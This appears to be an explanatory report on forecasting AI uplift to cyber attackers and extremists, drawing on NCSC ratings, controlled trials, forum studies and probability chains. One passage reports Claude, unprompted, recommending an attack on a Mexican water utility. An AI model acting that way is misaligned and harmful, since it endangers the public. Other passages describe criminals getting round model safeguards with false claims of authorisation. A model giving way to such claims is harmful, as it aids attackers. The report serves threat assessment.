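In January 2024 NCSC estimated uplift for whole classes of attacker over the next two years:

| Attacker | Reconnaissance (researching the target) | Phishing and other trickery, stealing passwords | Tools (malware, exploits) | Lateral movement (moving through a network) | Exfiltration (copying data out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
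| Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Moderate uplift | Uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | Uplift |
| Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | No uplift | Uplift |

NCSC's scale is a little confusing because plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift". One cell in the table also gives a probability instead of an amount of uplift. NCSC saw a "realistic possibility", or a 40–50% chance, that highly capable states had enough malware to train a model to write new kinds that evade detection.

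Novices got the highest rating for how much AI helps with phishing, or tricking people with fake messages, because phishing is mostly writing. Generative AI avoids the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often give these messages away, and novices could use public models without building anything. Professional gangs had less to gain because they could already pay someone who wrote well in the victim's language. The novices' rating was for improvement "from low base", so a novice who improves a great deal may still be less dangerous than an expert who hardly improves.

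NCSC gave lateral movement the lowest ratings because it expected AI to make existing techniques more efficient but the work to still rely on human expertise. Experts could use the techniques they know faster, but novices who know none would gain nothing from the added efficiency. This reasoning holds only as long as AI assists a person instead of doing the job itself.

Uplift can also pass from one of the three classes to another. NCSC expected organised groups to sell AI-enabled tools to novices, who could then benefit without having the sellers' skill.

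### Four kinds of evidence

The NCSC's ratings were expert judgements, and the published table includes no measurements. Analysts now have more evidence, but only some of it compares results with and without AI.

| Evidence | What it measures | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether a model can complete set tasks | Sometimes the time a human expert takes |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether specialists can get dangerous help from a model | Usually only the specialists' opinion |
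| Controlled trials | How much better people do with AI | Yes |
| Observed operations | What real attackers did with AI | No |

Many cyber benchmarks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI has also built larger simulations, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models did better the more computing power the testers let them use, with no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester allowed too little computing power.

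Red-teamers try to make a model do harm so that its developer can fix the problem. They know which details matter in an attack, but they may struggle to judge how much an answer would help a beginner. It helps to compare people who have the model with people who don't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 biology exercise in which all 15 teams had the web and some also had a language model. The model made no significant difference.

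Controlled trials measure uplift most directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 people, half of whom could use AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, so AI may have mainly helped them get started. Safeguards also slowed people down, and half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

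A later trial found much larger effects. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 penetration testers (people who hack systems with permission to find their weaknesses) eight hours to attack identical simulated networks. Half could use the AI agent Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The others could use ordinary hacking software but no language model, which is the right comparison for measuring uplift.

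The testers with AI scored 66 points on average, against 27 for those without. Thirteen of the 20 with AI broke into the internal network, compared with three of the others, but the highest individual score came from someone working without AI. The agent scored 76 when the researchers ran it by itself, but it never reached the internal network. Judged on points alone, it would seem more dangerous than the average tester with AI, yet it would not have helped a thief who needed files from that network.

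The two trials used different people, tasks and models, so they don't establish whether novices or experts gain more from AI. Results from a hacking competition suggest that experts do. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that experienced teams did better with AI agents and weaker teams did worse. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because the two groups of teams may have differed in other ways.

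Trials can also mislead when the task is artificial. For example, biology novices were about four times as accurate with AI on computer tasks, but a trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure.

### Test scores and real attacks

Even a perfect measure of uplift wouldn't show whether criminals will use a tool. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers too often treat a high test score as direct evidence of risk. They say an assessment should also consider who would adopt the tool and how much harm they would do with it. Criminals are more likely to adopt a tool that cuts costs, reaches more victims, needs little expertise or gets past defences. The harm depends on who uses the tool, whether the attack is new, and whether the tool lets more people attack.

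Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models write good phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sharp fall in attacks that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. This suggests that writing the emails was not what limited phishing. Some scammers may not want better emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that obvious scams are useful because only the most gullible people reply.

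The argument is good, but the phishing figures can't fully support it. They count attacks, and AI might make each email more successful without increasing the number sent.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models on 100 realistic requests for help with hacking. The models agreed to at least 90% of the requests and gave correct answers to between a third and just over half. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques and was of little use to people without technical knowledge.

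Defenders of broad testing reply that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so evaluations should serve as an early warning. An attack that looks impractical today may become practical when a model gets cheaper or easier to use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably misses important factors, but point out that researchers have to set priorities because they can't study everything.

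Both sides can be right, because they answer different questions. A company deciding what to defend against this month needs to know what criminals are using. A forecaster looking two years ahead also needs to know what criminals could soon use, because waiting for evidence that they are using it would make the forecast too late.

### Speed, scale and depth

Studying real operations avoids the problem of artificial tests. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

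One of Anthropic's cases is a political hacker who used stolen API keys for a month. Working alone, the hacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, which is evidence of scale. The hacker also built a search engine, with tens of millions of rows of stolen data, for looking up people linked to a political movement, which shows how much further one person could take the attack after the break-ins. As evidence of speed, Anthropic describes criminals who went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

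These measurements cover what happened with AI. Judging uplift also requires estimating what the same people would have done without AI, and the report has no measured comparison. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is the investigators' judgement, and a very talented hacker working alone would look much the same from outside. Investigators could make a better estimate by comparing a group's operations before and after it began using AI, though the group might have improved for other reasons.

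### What 832 banned accounts show

If AI can do expert work for beginners, some of the usual signs of skill should become less useful. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

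Using many techniques was once a reasonable sign of skill, because somebody had to learn each one, but now it may mainly reflect the model's capabilities. The study can't show how much has changed because it has no comparable group of attackers who didn't use AI. It also covers only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it may leave out beginners who tried one thing and gave up.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of the study, gives each actor a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues add these factors rather than multiplying them as Singer does, because they want to notice a user who accidentally creates a working cyber weapon without hostile intent. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the score is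 not a forecast, and they say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk actor. Only 54 of the 832 actors used AI for it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. Some of that difference may come from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues say lateral movement is among the activities they weight most heavily.

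They expect the software that attackers build around a model to become a better guide. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a spying campaign in which AI agents carried out most stages of the attacks with little human help. The attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used, but got the maximum risk score of 100. This gives forecasters another reason to ask which obstacle AI removed instead of counting an actor's uses of it.

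### How quickly a judgement expires

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same challenges to AI agents available that April. The agents solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost none of the human participants had solved. The total cost was less than $20, and the researchers' instructions required no real knowledge of hacking.

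The trial correctly measured what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but by the time the results came out, they were out of date as a guide to what a novice could do. The follow-up is also limited, because it tested agents instead of recruiting new novices, and nobody was defending the simulated systems. But it removes much of the reason to think that a lack of skill would stop the novice who wants to steal customer records, at least if the company has left known flaws unfixed.

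AISI tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models tested that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than the faster trend predicted. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

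Over the two years that NCSC's table covered, doubling every eight months would make the tasks 8 times as long, while doubling every 4.7 months would make them about 34 times as long. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and a model that can do tasks 34 times as long won't necessarily cause 34 times as much harm. Some tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. A newer version of Claude Mythos completed all of AISI's attack simulations, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

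Developers can restrict access to their strongest models, but this may not delay criminals for long. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the best open-weight model it had tested, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. The gap had previously been six to ten months. Developers can't stop someone from using a downloaded model by closing their account.

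Analysts should therefore state which models a capability judgement is based on and what would change it. For the novice, the judgement might read: "Agents available in April 2026 can probably get this person through a poorly maintained network that nobody is watching. We have no good evidence about networks with active defenders. We should review this judgement when a test against active defenders appears, or by March 2027 at the latest."

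## Judging who intends harm and whether they would use AI

AI agents may now let a novice hack a poorly maintained network, but most people who could use them this way don't want to rob anyone, and some who do will stick with methods they already know. An analyst judging intent therefore has to ask whether the actor wants to cause this harm, and then whether they would use AI to do it.

It is easy to forget to ask whether people who intend harm would use AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss adversarial examples, which are pictures that a program has altered slightly so that image-recognition software misreads them. Since 2013 researchers have written thousands of papers about them, and some have demonstrated attacks that might fool a self-driving car. Yet in early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case of a criminal successfully using such pictures to do harm in the real world.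 People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. A forecaster who knew that the attack worked and that criminals dislike cameras might have wrongly predicted its use every year for a decade.

### Whether the actor wants the harm

Analysts have five main kinds of evidence, and the value of each depends on the actor:

| Evidence | States | Criminals | Political groups | Lone attackers |
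|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Leaders may threaten in order to deter, and deny what they plan | Often sales talk | Common, but often from supporters who will never act | Sometimes the only warning, though many people who make threats do nothing |
| Past acts | A good guide to the targets they care about | A good guide for as long as the method pays | Useful once the group has a record | Usually none |
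| Recruitment | Mostly secret | Shows which skills a gang lacks, not whom it will rob | Shows that a group is growing, not that it will attack | None |
| Purchases | Hard to tell from ordinary defence spending | Stolen passwords point to theft, but an AI account shows very little | Often everyday goods | Often everyday goods |
| Preparation | May be a contingency plan that nobody means to use | Strong evidence, but often visible only after the crime | Strong evidence, if anyone is watching the group | Strong evidence, but may last only hours or days |

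Statements are the easiest evidence of intent to find and to misread. According to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025), the Middle East Media Research Institute found supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda increasingly discussing how they might use AI in future. This is evidence that supporters are interested, but not that they have a plan. On criminal forums, the person posting may not be a criminal. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, warn that analysts from governments and security firms keep false identities on these forums and have to post regularly to be trusted. One analyst could cite another undercover analyst's post as evidence of intent.

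An offer to pay for AI is stronger evidence that someone would use it than talk is. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues collected, one person offered $120 an hour for help setting up an AI system for "non-legal questions", and another wanted to hire a developer to build a tool that could open hundreds or thousands of Twitter accounts a day. Both were apparently prepared to pay for AI, although neither named a victim in their advert.

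Even apparent preparation can be a misleading sign of what someone intends. One French-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report registered a web address that imitated the French national police. Anthropic's investigators think the address was probably just branding for the criminal's online shop, which sold stolen card details, although it looked like the start of a phishing campaign.

Past acts are most useful for forecasting what a persistent actor will do. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations targeted by GTG-20006, the apparent Russian espionage group. Ukraine and military drones were recurring themes, so it would be reasonable to expect similar targets in future. But an analyst can use an actor's record only after working out who the actor is, and this has become harder. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic says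 that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, so investigators have to rely more on what the attackers took and from whom. Counts of past incidents by motive help only a little, because they cover only the attackers who were noticed.

### Whether the actor would choose AI

An analyst can judge whether an actor who intends harm would use AI by comparing AI with the actor's next best method on cost, reliability, the risk of being caught and the actor's familiarity with each.

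In this invented example, the telephone fraudster currently forges invoices and is considering calls in a cloned voice. A forged invoice costs £20 to prepare and brings in £10,000 one time in 50, for an average profit of £180. A call costs £100 and brings in the same amount one time in 20, for an average profit of £400. On money alone, the fraudster should switch. But suppose each call adds a 1% chance of arrest, and the fraudster would give up £30,000 to avoid arrest. The added risk is then equivalent to losing £300 per call, which reduces the value of a call to £100. The fraudster should therefore keep forging invoices, even though the cloned voice fools more clerks.

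Reliability matters to criminals because they have no recourse when a tool fails. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and continued. An outside analyst noticed that the agent may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom and had not encrypted the victim's data reversibly. Such errors make a ransom hard to collect, because the victim has nowhere to send the money and gains nothing by paying.

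The same article reports that early AI-assisted attackers often left servers exposed and left prompts in their malware, which helps investigators. The choice of AI model also affects the risk of being caught. Dupont and colleagues found forum members weighing three unsatisfactory options. Mainstream models such as ChatGPT worked best, but they refused some requests and their developers could watch what users did. Models that members ran on their own computers were private but weaker. Tools sold for crime promised no restrictions, but members suspected that many were scams or ChatGPT under another name. *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) reports that Islamic State has similar worries about anonymity.

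Familiarity may eventually matter more than the other three. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025), a security consultant and former head of research at the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate, points out that extremists were slow to adopt cryptocurrency when few other people used it. Chatbots already had hundreds of millions of users when he wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot about everything may ask it about an attack without considering alternatives. Wells therefore expects AI to appear in more terrorism cases, but warns that this may reflect ordinary habits rather than a new tactic.

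Some actors also reject a useful tool on principle. Members of the more technical criminal forums look down on AI-written code because they value craftsmanship. Asia Times reports that some posts in jihadist circles called reliance on AI a sign of ignorance and weak religious knowledge.

### What criminals did with AI

Dupont and colleagues studied 163 discussions on 21 forums from January to July 2025. The most common theme was how to misuse mainstream AI products, including how to get round their safeguards. Members mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 of them came up only once or twice.

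In the largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of criminal forums, found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI-related terms between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Interest in AI was high, but its use was patchy. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they could already download ready-made scripts that worked. People who could program found AI useful, mostly for routine work they would otherwise have done with a search engine, and often for their day jobs or hobbies. The makers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

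Criminals did adopt AI where they already relied on automation, using it to fill spam websites with text, run social media bots and chat with the victims of romance scams. These schemes make very little money per website or victim, so anything that increases the volume is worth trying. Safeguards also made it harder to build a criminal business on AI, because by late 2024 a method of getting round them typically worked for a week at most.

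Hughes and colleagues then extended their data to July 2026 and found that forum members began adopting Claude for coding in large numbers from January. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

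*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined which stages of fraud people discuss AI in, using about 373,000 posts and comments from fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, between 2018 and January 2026. AI terms appeared in only 0.30% of them. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT, but 62% of all mentions were in the hacking community. The communities for exploiting banks and laundering money had only eight mentions between them. The paper says that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, which seems too strong, since AI terms appeared in 1% of the hacking community's posts and comments and less elsewhere.

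Mentions of AI are an imperfect measure of its use. A launderer who uses a chatbot every day may never mention it, and Dupont and colleagues note that criminals keep their most valuable methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked well would normally lead to guides and services for sale, and they found few. This argument is good for the open forums they studied but weaker for closed groups.

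That may explain why Anthropic's account is so different. Anthropic reports that AI agents that can run much of an attack have spread to every type of actor it investigated, including states, criminals and political hackers. But Anthropic picked its most notable cases, whereas the forum researchers studied many ordinary members. The most likely explanation is that a minority of capable attackers had adopted AI heavily by 2026, while most petty criminals used it for routine tasks.

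In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Benoît Dupont proposes tracking future developments by measuring what share of criminal products claim to use AI, since sellers have no reason to hide a selling point. But sellers do have a reason to make false claims, so this would be a better measure of what buyers want than of what the products do.

### The UK's 2023 judgement

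In October 2023 the UK government judged it "highly likely" (80–90%) that, over the period to 2025, criminals would take up generative AI as quickly as the public did. It also said that some innovative groups and individuals would be early adopters, which adds little because every population has some.

Scoring the judgement requires AI adoption rates for criminals and for everybody else. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of criminals, and the forum studies count discussions instead of users. The judgement could reasonably mean that criminals would use chatbots in their lives generally, which is probably true because most criminals are ordinary people with phones. It could also mean that they would use AI to commit crimes as readily as other people used it for work, but the forum evidence up to the end of 2025 leans against that. Without adoption data for criminals, the verdict has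 to be "cannot be judged" under either reading.

The finding for 2026 is closer to what the government predicted. Hughes and colleagues write that forum members took up Claude much as "legitimate industry" did, meaning at about the same time and for similar work. But this happened after the forecast period, and it compares people on hacking forums with professional programmers, not with the general population. The government did warn that adoption by such a broad range of actors would be difficult to monitor.

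### What extremists did with AI

In September 2025 Wells concluded that terrorists and violent extremists had been slow to adopt AI, slower than organised criminals. Islamic State's Khorasan branch used an AI-generated newsreader to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but this didn't become routine. An analysis of far-right British groups and personalities on X found AI-generated content in only about 2% of their posts between January and May 2025. A 16-year-old used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare before stabbing people at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. But Wells saw no public case in which AI had supplied something hard to get elsewhere. He suggested that extremists may have been satisfied with their existing methods.

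However, Fortune (2025) reported that American lawmakers were told Islamic State and al-Qaeda had held workshops to teach supporters to use AI. Running a workshop takes effort, so it is better evidence than an enthusiastic post that a group wants its supporters to use AI, though it doesn't show what the supporters did afterwards.

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, published a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. It drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both main factions used AI to help with weapons, plan tactics, protect their security and review missions. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich says the groups had units dedicated to AI and organised training in how to use chatbots. One former fighter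 said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." He was comparing AI with experimenting with explosives, so even a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes could have seemed safer.

This is the best evidence against the view that extremists have been slow to adopt AI, but the interviewees had all left the movement, outsiders can't easily check what they said, and one movement can't represent all the others. It's also unclear when the interviews took place. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* dates them to 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. If the earlier dates are right, Boko Haram was already using AI when Wells wrote, and the public evidence had missed it. If the later dates are right, it may have started afterwards.

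Researchers who rely on published material will see AI used in propaganda long before they see it used in attack planning, because groups hide their planning. Finding little public evidence that a group plans attacks with AI is therefore a weak reason to think it has rejected doing so.

### When capability creates intent

Some people decide to do harm and then choose a tool, but a tool can also prompt the intent, partly because it is cheap. In 2023 a seller on one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied offered to make a fake nude picture of "any girl" for $1. By early 2026 users of the chatbot Grok could make sexualised pictures of real people themselves. A teenager with a passing urge to humiliate a classmate would probably not have joined a criminal forum and paid a stranger, but might well type a sentence into an app.

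An AI system can also give someone the idea for a crime. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who was using Claude to survey possible targets. Without being asked, Claude found the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, identified it as critical infrastructure and recommended attacking it. The attack failed. ThreatDown sells security software and has an interest in alarming stories, but if its account is right, the attacker did not intend to attack a water utility until Claude suggested it.

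AI might even give a motive for crime to people who never use it to commit one. Many members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied feared losing their day jobs in IT to AI, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* warns that this could drive them and others towards more cybercrime. Nobody has yet measured such an effect.

An analyst can't estimate intent once and reuse the figure as capability spreads. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 students can make a convincing fake picture of a classmate, and that 100 of those 1,000 (10%) want to (the figures are invented). Then a free app gives everyone the ability. Applying the same 10% to all 100,000 would give 10,000, which is far too many, because the students who had already learned the skill were more likely than the others to want to make such a picture. If 0.5% of the other 99,000 already wanted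 to, the total becomes 595. If the app also gives people the idea and raises that share to 1%, the total is 1,090.

The analyst should estimate intent based on how expensive and easy to use an AI app is likely to be during the forecast period. A safeguard that makes the app harder to use may reduce intent as well as capability, since people with only a passing urge will give up first.

### Reading intent from use logs

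AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, but they can't easily infer intent from these requests because honest and dishonest people ask for the same things. A penetration tester and a thief both want to know whether a server has a certain flaw, and a biologist and a poisoner may need the same facts about a toxin. Stated reasons don't reliably distinguish them either, because people can lie. One forum member advised others to tell the Chinese model DeepSeek that they had a company's written permission to test its security, which a real tester would also say.

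Sometimes the same person earns rewards for reporting security flaws and also extorts companies. Anthropic investigated a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a gang that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The affiliate claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. Someone who saw only the conversations about finding those flaws could not have told whether the affiliate was seeking a reward or planning extortion.

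The number of innocent users makes the problem much worse. Suppose an AI service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,089 |

Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is malicious, even though the detector seems accurate. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 111,000.

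The flag is still useful as a first filter, because a flagged user is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as a user picked at random. If a second check were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave 81 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones, few enough for people to investigate. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since the second check would tend to flag the same penetration testers as the first.

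A forecaster can learn almost nothing from the total number of flags about how many users are malicious. The detector would flag 100,000 people even if nobody on the service were malicious, and doubling the number of malicious users to 200 would raise the total only from 100,089 to 100,178.

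## Combining the judgements into a probability

The three common ways to combine judgements of capability and intent are adding scores, multiplying scores, and multiplying probabilities. Adding scores is the easiest but the most misleading. Multiplying probabilities takes more work, but it gives an estimate that people can compare with what happens.

### Adding and multiplying scores

Suppose an analyst rates capability and intent each as none, low, medium or high, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and adds the two scores. A sound engineer with voice-cloning software but no intent to rob anybody scores 3 (3 + 0), the same as a clumsy fraudster with low capability and medium intent (1 + 2).

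Multiplying the scores, as in Singer's formula, gives the engineer 0 and the fraudster 2, but this works only if the scale includes zero. If the lowest rating is 1, the engineer scores 3 × 1 = 3 and looks more dangerous than the fraudster.

Multiplying scores can rank threats in the wrong order, and the result is not a probability. Suppose "low" means a 5% chance, "medium" 20% and "high" 90%. Capability is the chance that a gang could make a convincing call in a cloned voice, and intent is the chance that it would make one if it could.

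| Gang | Capability | Intent | Score | Probability of a convincing call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low (5%) | High (90%) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4.5% |
| B | Medium (20%) | Medium (20%) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4% |

Gang B has the higher score, but gang A is slightly more likely to make the call.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also objects that high, medium and low labels depend heavily on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to track small changes in what AI can do. If a new model raised a gang's chance of making a convincing call from 4% to 8%, the risk would double, but an analyst might well rate the gang "low" both times.

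### Chaining probabilities

The better method is to estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year, then convert that into the chance of at least one:

Expected successes a year = actors with intent × share who attempt × chance of success

Probability of at least one success = 1 − e^(−expected successes)

Here *e* is about 2.718. The conversion is necessary because the number of successes varies from year to year. With an average of two a year, some years would have four and some would have none, and the formula subtracts the chance of none from 1.

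Each factor applies only to the actors who remain after the previous one. The analyst counts the groups that want to carry out the attack and have enough skill to try it, estimates what share of them will try this year, and then estimates how often an attempt succeeds.

Suppose that 20 groups want to break into banks' payment systems, 10% of them try in a given year, and 1% of attempts succeed. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The table shows two ways in which AI might change the result:

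| Case | Groups | Share who attempt | Chance of success | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 10% | 1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 20 | 10% | 2% | 0.04 | 4% |
| AI makes many more groups able to try | 2,000 | 10% | 1% | 2 | 86% |

Widening the pool of able actors can matter much more than helping the existing ones. Doubling any factor in the formula has the same effect, but some factors have more room to grow. If an expert group already succeeds half the time, AI can at most double its successes, but the number of people able to try could grow a hundredfold if skill was all they lacked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that AI could greatly expand the pool of people able to cause severe harm. It adds that AI could help attackers avoid getting caught, which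 might also raise the share of able people who try.

The 86% is probably too high, because it assumes the newcomers are just like the original 20 groups. If only 2% of the 1,980 newcomers try, and 0.2% of their attempts succeed, they add about 0.08 expected successes. The chance of at least one success then rises to about 9%, which is still nearly five times the original figure.

The formula also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which may be wrong if all the groups use the same AI tool. Suppose there is a 50% chance that banks find a way to block the tool completely, and that if they don't, an average of four attacks will succeed. The expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of at least one success falls from 86% to 49%.

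### Attacks with several steps

The chance that an attack succeeds often has to be estimated step by step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having worked. If a thief has a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of then reaching the server with the files, and an 80% chance of then copying them out, the attack has a 16% chance of succeeding. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account.

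Alternative routes need a different calculation. If a phishing email would get the thief in 30% of the time and a software flaw 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%, assuming the two routes are independent.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, and subtract the harm expected without AI. The difference is the harm AI adds, whether through more attempts, more successes or more damage each time. Most of their inputs for cyber attacks are their own illustrative guesses. They found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any number.

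### How errors multiply

If an analyst makes a threefold error in the same direction on each of three factors, the product will be 27 times too high or too low. The true value behind an estimate of 0.02 expected successes could then be anything from 0.0007 to 0.54, so the chance of at least one success would be between 0.07% and 42%. On the British probability yardstick, that range runs from "remote chance" to "realistic possibility".

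Errors often partly cancel, because the analyst may guess too high on one factor and too low on another. If the three errors are unrelated and each is typically about threefold, the combined error is typically about sevenfold (3 to the power of √3). But an analyst who overrates AI in general will probably overrate all three factors, in which case the errors don't cancel.

Threefold errors are not unusually large for this subject. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cyber crime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that. The two figures are compatible because the FBI counts only what victims report to it, but an analyst who started from the wrong one would get a very different answer even before considering AI.

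Estimates of how much AI changes a risk are usually more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. If the analyst has the number of groups wrong by a factor of three, the estimates with and without AI are both wrong by that factor, and the ratio between them does not change. The judgement that AI roughly doubles the risk may therefore be sound even when the size of the risk is unknown.

### Starting from a base rate and updating it

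Forecasters can check the chain against a base rate. Suppose the chain implies two successful attacks a year without AI, but nobody has recorded one in the past ten years. If the chain were right, the chance of ten years without an attack would be about two in a billion, so at least one factor must be badly wrong, unless attacks happened and nobody noticed.

The analyst can then adjust the base rate as evidence arrives. This works best if the analyst chooses the indicators in advance and writes down how much each would change the estimate, because almost any news can seem to confirm a theory afterwards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who overestimates a risk because of a recent, high-profile failure.

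Take a base rate of 2% a year for gangs that use a cloned voice. The analyst decides that the indicator will be a gang collecting recordings of a company director. Suppose that 60% of the gangs that go on to use a cloned voice do this first, and that 3% of the others do it for some other reason. When police see a gang collecting recordings, the new probability is:

(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 29%

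If police have watched the gang closely and have not seen it collecting recordings, the probability falls to 0.8%. The estimate depends as much on the 3% as on the 60%. If 30% of the other gangs collected recordings, rather than 3%, seeing a gang do it would raise the estimate only to about 4%.

An analyst who sees a second indicator can repeat the calculation with that indicator's ordinary rates only if the two indicators are independent. A gang that collects recordings will probably also buy cloning software, so the purchase is weaker evidence than it would be on its own.

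Analysts can also update the factors in the chain as new data comes in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* suggests treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert puts the chance of success at 10% and the estimate is given the weight of 20 cases, it counts as two successes in 20 attempts. If investigators then record nine successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is 11 out of 50, or 22%.

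The paper recommends Bayesian networks for larger problems. These are diagrams in which each box is a variable, such as the skill of the attackers or the quality of an AI model's code, and arrows show which variables affect which others. When new evidence changes one box, software recalculates the rest. The method can combine test results, incident reports and opinion, but someone has to keep supplying evidence and checking that the arrows still make sense.

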